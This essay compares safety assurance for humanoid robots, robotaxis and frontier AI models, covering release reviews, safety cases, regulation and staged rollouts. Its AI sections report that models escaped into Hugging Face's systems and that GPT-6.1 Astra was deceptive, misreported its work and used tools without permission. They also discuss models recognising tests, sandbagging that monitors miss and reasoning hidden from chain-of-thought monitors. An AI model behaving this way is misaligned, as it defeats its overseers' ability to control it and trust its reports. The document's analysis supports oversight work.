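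At Cheraw, Digit does a job that a person did until 2025. According to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, each trip with a basket takes about a minute, and Agility's engineers map the site and set up the task before the robot starts. The robot stays behind plexiglass because it cannot detect people nearby. Wilkins reports in *Factory Paying Human Worker to Watch Robot Worker All Day* that an Agility contractor watches it throughout. The barrier and the contractor make this a cautious first stage, but also an expensive one, because a person still spends the day watching the robot.

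Agility has been slow to remove the barrier between its Digit robots and people. In November 2024 its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, was confident that within 24 months the company would deliver a humanoid that could work safely alongside people, according to Agility Robotics (2024). That period has passed, and Digit still works in guarded cells. The company now expects to give early customers Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and to put it on general sale by the end of that year. GXO's next two warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, will start with the current model in early 2027 and switch to Digit 5 when they can.

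Agility deserves credit for the delay if it is waiting because the robot isn't ready, and its founders have been fairly open about the problem. Jonathan Hurst called safety "the biggest blocker to adoption" in an investor briefing, according to *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger* (Demaitre, 2026). In his *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (2026), Damion Shelton told US senators that safety often lags behind technical ability, as it had with self-driving vehicles. He argued for gaining experience in controlled environments first and said the industry owed the public "a solid safety argument backed by data".

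Experience behind a barrier can supply only part of that argument. It shows how often Digit drops a tote or falls over, but it includes almost no encounters with people. Removing the barrier, like Waymo's move from city streets to freeways, adds a danger that the previous stage largely excluded. With the fence still in place, Agility could narrow the gap by testing Digit 5's detection on moving dummies, then on trained staff, and recording every late or missed stop.

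Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had helped build more than 30,000 cars in a trial at BMW. The robots ran for 1,250 hours, or about 125 ten-hour shifts, which is a respectable test of endurance for a new machine. But the trial also leaves open how the robots would behave around workers who walk past without thinking about them.

The Chinese trials are harder to judge. Nexithon Technologies reports that PIABOT's robot cut the time for each seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. Eight hours without an error is a good result, but a fault that occurs once a week would probably not appear in that time. China has far more humanoids than the US, but an HSBC analyst estimates that only about half of Chinese demand comes from factories, with 20% from exhibitions and demonstrations.

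### Injuries and a safety complaint

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) found 41 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2017. About four in five involved robots fixed in place, and in most of them the robot struck the worker. Many of the victims were doing maintenance inside the space that the fence was supposed to keep empty, a danger that an integrator will miss by considering only normal production.

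We can't calculate a death rate from those 41 deaths because nobody counted the hours people spent near robots. The total also comes from a period when most robots worked behind fences. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, a NIOSH article by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, discusses deaths involving newer kinds of robot. It describes the spread of robots as both promising and potentially concerning, since a machine that takes over a hazardous task may also work much closer to people.

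Humanoids have no comparable public record. Even if Digit injured nobody in its 65,000 hours, its true injury rate could plausibly be as high as one per about 22,000 hours, the usual 95% upper limit. That would be roughly one injury a year among 11 robots working 2,000 hours each. The rate could be even higher on a shared floor, because the barriers kept people away from Digit during those hours.

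Figure's former head of product safety sued the company in California in November 2025, alleging that it had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. In his complaint, he says he warned executives that the company's robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false. The question of how dangerous the robots are is easier to settle than why he was dismissed, because Figure could have an outside laboratory measure how hard they can strike at the speeds its software permits, and publish the results.

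### A robot in the home

1X, a robotics company based in California, opened orders for its home humanoid, NEO, on October 28, 2025. 1X's *NEO Home Robot* lists two options: early access for $20,000, or a subscription for $499 a month with later delivery. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers reserved 10,000 robots in five days. Each reservation needed only a $200 deposit, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many people will keep a robot after living with it.

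By April 30, 2026, six months later, 1X was giving robots to its own employees to test at home. It promised to deliver the first customers' robots in 2026 and others later. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of the year as the target for private deliveries. Public reports since then have not clearly confirmed a delivery to a paying household. Waymo also started with employees, but it had driven for years with trained specialists before it sold a ride, whereas 1X took orders while still teaching NEO basic chores.

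A home has no integrator, fence or trained workforce. It may have a toddler, a dog and a flight of stairs, and 1X can't inspect 10,000 houses for such hazards. For safety, the company relies mainly on the robot's build, which limits force. NEO has a soft body, weighs 66 pounds (30 kilograms) and moves its joints with tendons. It weighs less than a quarter as much as Digit 5, so a fall should do much less damage. However, 1X rates it to lift 154 pounds, and a machine that strong can hurt someone if the software that limits its force fails. ISO 25785-1 won't set safety requirements for home robots when it comes out, because it covers only industrial sites.

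When NEO can't do a chore, a 1X employee can do it by remote control. This is teleoperation, which differs from the remote assistance a robotaxi receives. Particle News reports that early buyers must consent to this remote training, in which staff see through the robot's cameras. It also reports that owners can authorise access, have people blurred in the picture and mark rooms as off limits.

If NEO keeps failing to grip wet glasses while loading the dishwasher, a remote expert can take over while the robot records its camera footage and the hand movements the expert directs. 1X can then train a model on many such recordings until it produces similar movements by itself. The method is efficient because people step in for the chores the robot most needs to learn. Early reviewers found NEO slow, unsteady and limited in what it could do alone, and 1X expects the recordings to help fix those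 faults. Agility also uses demonstrations by remote operators, alongside simulation, to develop its robots' skills.

The same arrangement can hide how much the robot does by itself. A loaded dishwasher looks the same whether NEO or a remote operator did the work, so customer satisfaction doesn't prove autonomy. Remote help is also expensive to scale. If 10,000 robots each needed an hour of it a day, 1X would need about 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. For each chore, 1X should publish the share that NEO completes without a remote operator, which it already has a commercial reason to know.

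The buyer has agreed to let a stranger see inside the house, but visiting friends, cleaners and children have not. Blurring their faces doesn't hide a letter on the table or a box of medicine. Anyone who broke into the remote connection would also control the robot's arms. Shelton told the Senate subcommittee that security researchers had found a flaw allowing remote takeover of a Chinese humanoid on sale in the US for less than $20,000. He co-founded a competitor, but the risk applies to any robot that can be controlled remotely, including NEO.

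### Approving an agent for one installation

The idea of an incomplete machine suits software agents well. The model is like the bare arm, and a firm completes it with accounts, tools, files, instructions and staff. One model might draft appointment reminders for a dentist and run the payroll for a company of 300 people. A mistake in a bank account number could leave the company's staff unpaid, but the dentist's agent never handles account numbers. The developer can test the model's general behaviour, as an arm maker tests its motors, but it can't judge an installation without knowing what the agent can access and what the firm will ask it to do.

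Many firms that install agents have nobody in the integrator's role to do that assessment. An employee grants access with a click, and the agent is at work ten minutes later. If a proper assessment took three working days, 5,000 firms would need 15,000 days of work, or about 68 people for a year. A manufacturer accepts the extra work because a robot cell is expensive and takes months to build anyway. A small firm with a cheap subscription will probably skip the assessment unless an insurer, a customer or the law requires it.

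Developers could make this affordable by fully assessing a few standard installations, perhaps including the workshop's invoice agent. A firm that kept the standard settings would only need to confirm that its own installation matched and run a few tests. If it added a tool or raised the limit, it would have to assess that change. This would work for jobs that many firms share, but not for an agent that may do whatever its users think of, because assessors cannot list the hazards of tasks they don't yet know. In practice, a general-purpose agent would receive approval for a growing list of uses.

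Integrators' way of calculating a robot's safe distance can also help firms limit the damage from a faulty software agent. The safe distance depends on how fast the robot moves and how long it takes to stop, and the damage depends in much the same way on how fast the agent works and how long it takes to stop. If an agent changes ten records a minute and its supervisor takes half an hour to notice a fault and stop it, it could spoil up to 300 records. The firm can slow the agent down, detect faults sooner or delay changes before they take effect, as the workshop does by holding payments for one day.

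The factory approach works less well for updates. A robot arm may run for years with little change, while the model behind a software agent may change overnight. Firms could keep the old version until the new one passes their own tests. That would be sensible for most changes, but it would leave known security flaws open for longer.

Even careful approval at each firm would miss faults that all the installations share. If the same malicious message fooled the model everywhere, each firm might see one odd payment and dismiss it. Usually only the developer could see the pattern across firms, so it would need enough information from each installation to recognise an attack, and a way to restrict the agent everywhere at once.

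## Deciding whether a release is ready, and who decides

A firm that installs a software agent starts with a model that its developer has already judged ready for release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company makes a similar judgement about its robotaxis in a review before it issues a software update that affects safety, enters a new area or introduces a new type of vehicle. The standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", which regulators and the industry use as their definition of safety, but somebody still has to decide how much residual risk that allows.

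### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò and colleagues, all at Waymo, list twelve criteria for deciding whether a release is ready. Three are about engineering, six about driving, and three about how the company handles the problems it finds.

| Group | Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | What could fail in the car or the service, and whether engineers have dealt with each serious cause |
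| Engineering | Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be, and how much damage it could do |
| Engineering | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each written requirement, and how risky any failures are |
| Driving | Collision avoidance | How the car responds when another road user creates a danger |
| Driving | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
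| Driving | Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows down or gets stranded when it shouldn't |
| Driving | Rules of the road | How well the car obeys traffic law |
| Driving | Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Driving | High severity | Situations that could badly injure someone, and how often testers still discover new ones |
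| Handling problems | Conservative severity estimates | Each software bug, judged by its worst plausible result |
| Handling problems | Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" on time |
| Handling problems | Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers on the road and suspend the service |

To test collision avoidance, engineers simulate conflicts that someone else starts, such as a van pulling out of a side street. They compare the car's response with that of a model driver who is sober and always watching the danger, a higher standard than the average motorist meets. Waymo grades conflicts with vehicles separately from conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, and each group of scenarios has its own pass mark, so good results at avoiding vans can't offset poor results at avoiding cyclists.

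The predicted crash rate combines real collisions with simulated ones. Engineers can simulate how a car's near miss during testing might have ended as a crash. They also compare each version with earlier ones, because an update that improves driving overall can make one manoeuvre worse.

Each criterion has an owner, a specialist who oversees the method and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then makes the decision and is accountable for it. The board can attach conditions, such as excluding dense fog from the operating domain, capping the fleet's mileage or sending the new version to a few cars first.

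The same people set the targets before each review begins. The owners propose them, the committee turns them into formal guidance and the board approves them. Suppose the target is at most two improper stops per 10,000 miles, and the new version averages 2.3. Because the target is already on record, anyone who wants to launch has to argue for an exception and can't claim that 2.5 had always seemed reasonable.

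Favarò and colleagues explain what Waymo measures but don't publish the targets its cars have to meet. Two companies could adopt all twelve criteria and still set targets that differ by a factor of ten. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure, and that minimum benchmarks can follow. That is a fair point about common standards, but Waymo could still publish its own targets.

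No criterion is decisive by itself. Nobody has a good way to combine the risks of a hacked car, a blocked ambulance and an injured pedestrian into one figure, so the reviewers use judgement to weigh the results. Favarò and colleagues note that a single event has sometimes blocked a deployment. But relying on judgement also makes it easier to excuse a weak result, and outsiders can't check whether that has happened.

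Waymo also judges for itself whether a release is ready. If it followed this procedure, its freeway service passed a review before its cars drove into closed construction zones in 2026. The reviewers may have overlooked the danger or thought it small, or a later version of the software may have introduced it. The public can't tell which, because Waymo hasn't published the targets and results for that review.

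### What a safety case adds

Waymo's safety case is broader than the review of any one release. In it, Waymo argues that its methods, if staff apply them properly, will keep unsafe versions off the road. The argument has a branch for each of the twelve criteria, in which Waymo claims that the criterion is reasonable and that the company's way of measuring it is credible.

One branch of a much simplified safety case might look like this:

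- **Claim:** the car avoids collisions that other road users start at least as well as an attentive driver.
- **Evidence:** it passed 5,000 simulated conflicts.
- **Objection:** engineers built those conflicts from crashes in Phoenix, where it rarely rains, and the company wants to open in a wet city.
- **Answer:** engineers repeated the tests with longer stopping distances, and the car still passed.

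The objection is the most useful line because without it, the 5,000 simulations would look like strong evidence for any city. Waymo's safety experts write the case independently of the staff who designed the methods, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This reduces the temptation to defend one's own work, though they all work for Waymo.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe and missed serious fire hazards they should have found.

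### California's outside check

A robotaxi company in California also needs the state's approval. Under the rules that the California DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, a company starts by testing with a safety driver, moves on to driverless testing, and only then applies to deploy. It must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones. It must also prepare a structured safety case that covers its hardware, software and operations. The previous rules barred autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, but developers of heavy trucks can now apply for permits.

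The mileage requirement is modest for light vehicles. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish a phase in 50 days, and that is far too little driving to measure the rate of rare, serious crashes. The required order probably matters more, because a company can no longer skip a stage it finds slow or embarrassing. The safety case also helps, because it gives officials an argument to question as well as a mileage total to check.

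Officials at the DMV have no commercial stake in the launch, but they get most of their evidence from Waymo, which does. They also can't replace Waymo's own review, because a California permit covers a company and its operating domain, and decisions about new software within that domain rest largely with the company. If an update makes the cars worse at detecting cyclists, Waymo's reviewers have the first chance to catch it.

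Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", which excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who lower the human average. The transport secretary authorises vehicles, and a named company is legally responsible for how each one drives. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, and to start a permit scheme for passenger pilots in spring 2026. Under that scheme, a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. The public can understand the British standard more easily than a figure of 50,000 miles, but officials still have to turn "careful and competent" into tests that a car can pass or fail.

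### Capability thresholds for AI models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, make most release decisions themselves. Several have published frameworks that set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

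Waymo uses crash rates to estimate how often ordinary driving will go wrong, whereas OpenAI's capability thresholds mainly have to account for what the worst user could do with a model, or what the model could do without permission. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Developers can't wait for such incidents to happen before estimating their rate, so OpenAI tests whether a model has the abilities that would make one possible.

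In the highest tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier. It treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. Specialists then look at other evidence, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model. When they can't rule out that a model has reached a new tier, OpenAI has sometimes acted as if it had.

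OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. It released the model less than four weeks later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. By then OpenAI had added stricter isolation inside the company, stronger protection against harmful cyber actions, and monitoring whenever the model operates tools.

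Crossing a capability threshold therefore raises the amount of protection the company has to provide rather than stopping the release, and people then have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's governance framework requires a written justification, including foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The justification closely resembles a safety case. OpenAI also publishes a report on each major model's tests and safeguards, called a system card. It gives outsiders much more detail about a particular release than Waymo's list of criteria does, although OpenAI chooses which tests to include.

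OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, along with most of its tiers for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It says it "may" consult outside experts, but doesn't commit to it. The company can also change its own rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. Coming that close is a good reason to revise a standard, but outsiders need to see the old and new versions to know whether the company has tightened it.

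### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing.

The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse at asking permission before acting, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. A persistent agent is useful partly because it doesn't keep stopping to ask, so the model's greater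 ability to work alone may be closely connected to its failure to ask permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI was trying to balance the model's persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

If a payment fails, an honest but limited invoice agent at the workshop would put the invoice on hold and tell the owner. An agent with GPT-6.1's faults might look for another payment service and then report that everything went normally. The bank's limits would still block some of what the agent tried, but the owner would lose her best source of information about what went wrong.

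The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's review can stop a launch. The company had a more capable product almost ready to sell and gave it up because of test results, apparently before any customer was harmed. Zeff describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that the same review would stop the next unsafe model. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026), but OpenAI's public explanation didn't specify what results would have met it. The company was also under unusual pressure, and a company under less pressure might decide differently about the same results. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day.

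OpenAI sometimes releases a model that is worse than its predecessor in some way. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it behaved better in most other tests. The company believes that a model's own good behaviour matters most and that monitoring is an extra safeguard. That may be right, but a reviewer who gave monitoring more weight could have refused GPT-6 Astra on the same evidence. As at Waymo, the decision depends on how reviewers weigh the criteria.

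GPT-6.1's cancellation cost OpenAI little time. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026).

### Reviews before employees use a model

OpenAI described its current procedure on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The procedure divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move between stages, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

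| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their normal work | The model's own behaviour, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | The model's own behaviour, classifiers and later investigation |

Robotaxi companies have no close equivalent to OpenAI's review before internal deployment. When Waymo opens a city to employees first, it keeps the number of trips small, and the cars do the same job they will do for the public. OpenAI's employees use a new model with access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. A badly behaved model could do serious damage there before any customer tried it. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model evades security restrictions, and replays records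 of past Codex work to see how the new model would have acted.

Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, attacks the model with automated tools and looks again at alerts from the internal stage. Outside organisations also test its most capable models. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and the board committee provides oversight. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions the group examines. If OpenAI published a list of the decisions that always go to the group, employees and outsiders could tell when someone had skipped that review.

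### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes produce reasoning about whether they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. If they do, a good test score is weaker evidence of how they will behave in normal use.

Cars can also behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen installed software in millions of diesel cars that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and its developer can't find that behaviour by reading a few lines of code.

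A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous fault, and a test catches the fault 90% of the time. A model without the fault always passes. After a pass, the chance that the model has the fault falls to about 1%:

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%

Now suppose a faulty model recognises the test four times in five and behaves well whenever it does. The test catches only 18% of faulty models, because 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. A pass then leaves a chance of about 8%:

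(0.10 × 0.82) ÷ (0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90) ≈ 8.4%

A developer learns almost nothing from a test that the model recognises as a test, even though the result looks the same as when the model doesn't recognise it. Repeating the test helps if the model sometimes fails to recognise it, but not if the model recognises it every time.

A failed test is usually more reliable evidence than a passed one. A model that deceives users during a test, when it might be expected to behave well, gives the developer a strong reason to worry. OpenAI's evidence against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore stronger than its evidence for releasing GPT-6 Astra, which rested largely on passed tests. One exception appears in the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed, where a model behaved more recklessly because it had concluded that it was in a simulation.

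After the July escape, in which OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra passed this test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model exceeded its scope 0% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards it has in normal use.

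That is a large improvement if Astra would behave the same way outside the test. A critic on the forum LessWrong doubts that the published evidence can show whether it would. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* finds that OpenAI used only three evaluations to compare how often Sol and Astra reasoned about being tested. Sol mentioned the test more often in two of them. That could mean that Astra notices tests less often, which would make its good results more trustworthy, or Astra may notice them just as often but not write it down. OpenAI's finding that Astra has more control over its chain of thought makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

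A model can also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that hides its skill at cyberattacks might stay below a capability threshold and get weaker safeguards than it needs. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform secretly, OpenAI's monitors didn't detect it. OpenAI wrote in the system card, as quoted by Transformer, that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is very worried that Astra is already sandbagging on safety tasks it dislikes.

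OpenAI replies that these results come mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. It also cites a simulation using more than 54,000 of its employees' Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is a reasonable reply about Astra's ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't answer the concern about sandbagging, because the company would also see few flags if the monitors were missing misbehaviour.

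A more direct answer is to make tests more like real work. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which uses past conversations to predict how a new model will behave after launch. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed, plus 120,000 records of internal coding work in which it simulated the agent's tools (AI Brief, 2026). The predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if OpenAI predicted a fault in 30 out of 100,000 conversations, the actual number would typically be around 20 or 45. Models were also less likely to recognise that they were being tested, and OpenAI found a fault called calculator hacking before release.

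Estimates that are off by a factor of 1.5 are accurate enough to compare two versions or to notice a common fault, but they are less useful for very rare faults. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of 1.3 million, and past conversations can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet. Deployment Simulation therefore has roughly the same role for models as Waymo's replay of past driving has for cars, and developers would still need to watch early users closely.

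### Who can refuse permission

Before June 2026, a US developer could release a model whenever it thought the model was ready. That month, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials wanted to approve access customer by customer. OpenAI described the result as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's agreement gave officials influence over who could use the model first, much as a permit might have, but a request has no published standard, deadline or route of appeal.

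California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which is one reason OpenAI wrote its governance framework. Unlike a robotaxi company, a developer doesn't need the state's permission to launch.

The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Developers still don't need approval before they launch a model. Many people may already be using a model by the time the Commission acts against it as dangerous, and a restriction in Europe wouldn't remove it elsewhere.

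Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, as Transformer explains in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

- **FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan: the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.
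- **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff: a developer would need approval before it released an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft: government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable when their models harmed third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to California's system for cars. Its main attraction is that the people deciding on a release would not profit from it. They could also require tests that the developer hadn't seen, which would help with models that recognise familiar tests.

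The main difficulty is how quickly new models come out. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, released GPT-6 Astra in September, planned GPT-6.1 for October and released GPT-6.2 in November. A regulator would have had four applications from one company in about five months, each for a product that can do thousands of different jobs. The DMV avoids much of that work because it doesn't have to approve every software update. Congress could copy this by requiring approval when a model crosses a capability threshold or gains much wider permissions, and leaving smaller updates to the developer under published rules. GPT-6 Astra would then have needed approval because of its cyber abilities, but GPT-6.1 might not have. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 because of deception and overreach, which a threshold based only on capability would miss.

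## Widening access step by step

A company that has approved a release still has to decide how many people get it on the first day and how quickly to add the rest. Waymo has launched in enough cities to have a routine for this. Its Dallas launch followed the whole routine, from the first test drives to a service open to anyone.

### Waymo in Dallas

Waymo began testing on roads in Dallas around May 2025, according to Electrek's *Waymo shuts down ‘can’t scale’ argument* (2025). In July, it announced that the service would open in 2026 (Waymo, *Introducing our next city*, 2025). Until December, employees drove the cars so that the system could map the roads and learn local driving behaviour (Axios, *Waymo's driverless cars to hit Dallas roads soon*, 2025).

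By then the cars could already drive, so the tests had a narrower purpose. In each new city, Waymo compares the cars' performance with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software if necessary (Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready*). Electrek mentions Texas's unusual U-turn laws as one example. This stage took six or seven months in Dallas, while Waymo's first pilot, in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, took years.

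In early December 2025 Waymo removed the safety drivers and gave driverless rides to employees only. It invited the first members of the public in February 2026 and added more on a rolling basis (Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026)). On August 4 it opened the service to everyone. By then nearly 150,000 people had ridden by invitation (Waymo's *From the road* (2026)), an average of about 900 new riders a day, so by its end the invited stage was a large service with a queue.

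Freeways and the airport came later still. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone, it was testing driverless cars at the terminals of Love Field and had not yet started driverless tests on the city's freeways. Waymo repeats a short version of the sequence for each new kind of road.

The employee stage reduces the number of trips more than it reduces the danger of each trip. Employees can also put up with a bad pickup point or a car that gets stuck, and report the problem in detail.

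The length of Waymo's invitation-only stage varies widely between cities. Waymo began inviting riders in San Antonio and Dallas on the same day, but it opened San Antonio to everyone only on October 14, more than two months after Dallas. It also opened San Diego and Tampa on October 14, after six weeks of invitations (Waymo's *From the road* (2026)). Shorter stages make sense if each new city presents fewer unexpected problems than the last. But Waymo's announcements don't include the conditions a city has to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether a stage ended because the cars had passed a test or because the depot was ready.

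Waymo invited its first Denver riders on September 1, the same day as in San Diego and Tampa, but Denver was not among the cities that opened in October (Prentzel (2026), in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). The Colorado Sun reported that the employee stage there had begun in July and covered a few neighbourhoods, including RiNo, Baker and Cherry Creek. Winter may be the reason for the longer wait, since Waymo chose Denver partly for its cold weather and six weeks of rides in September and October provide little evidence about snow.

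### Tesla in Austin

Tesla put paying passengers in its cars much earlier in the process. It launched its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, with about 10 Model Y cars in the south of the city. The cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, though bad weather could limit service, and each carried a Tesla employee in the passenger seat as a safety monitor. Most of the first invitations went to Tesla's prominent online supporters, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*.

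A monitor in the passenger seat is a weaker safeguard than a safety driver, because the steering wheel and pedals are on the other side of the car. The early feedback was less useful because the riders chosen were enthusiasts, who tend to forgive faults.

In December, Tesla tested cars with nobody inside. On January 22, 2026, it began carrying customers without a safety monitor in "a few" cars, and planned to raise the proportion of these cars over time (Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026)).

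| Step | Waymo in Dallas | Tesla in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Public rides with an employee aboard to supervise | None | From June 22, 2025 |
| Driverless operation without public riders | Employee rides from early December 2025 | Tests with empty cars in December 2025 |
| First driverless rides for the public | February 2026 | January 22, 2026 |
| No monitor or safety driver in any car | Early December 2025 | Some time in 2026; accounts differ |

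Accounts differ by about two months on when Tesla removed its last Austin monitors. *Tesla’s Robotaxi Turns 1. Here’s How Far It’s Actually Come* (Tesla North, 2026) describes the whole Austin service as unsupervised by June. In late August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) was still cautious about saying so. When a company removes its staff one car at a time, the change has no single date. Unless the company publishes how many cars run in each mode, outsiders have to estimate the numbers by checking whether the cars they see have monitors inside.

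One advantage of removing monitors car by car is that the company can compare supervised and unsupervised cars on the same streets in the same weeks, and if the unsupervised ones do worse, only a few are on the road. Waymo's sequence has a different advantage. Employees take the first driverless rides, and the public rides only after those have gone well.

Tesla soon went from a few cars to many. On July 22 it reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), and six weeks later it reported 1 million miles (Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). The fleet's daily average rose nearly sevenfold, from about 2,100 unsupervised miles in the first six months to about 14,400 in the next six weeks. Even if "notable" covers every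 injury, a clean record over 380,000 miles is compatible with a true rate as high as one per 127,000 miles, so Tesla was expanding quickly on fairly little evidence.

On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this total included supervised driving. If it didn't, the daily average had risen about sevenfold again. By then Tesla was also running the Cybercab in Austin and Dallas. The Cybercab is a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla can't go back to using a safety driver in it.

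Tesla and Waymo now compete publicly over mileage. For one week in October, Tesla drove more miles in Austin than Waymo, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, declared victory, although Waymo was driving seven times as many miles nationally (Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). This competition gives both companies a reason to widen access sooner than their evidence supports.

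### Four controls on an approved release

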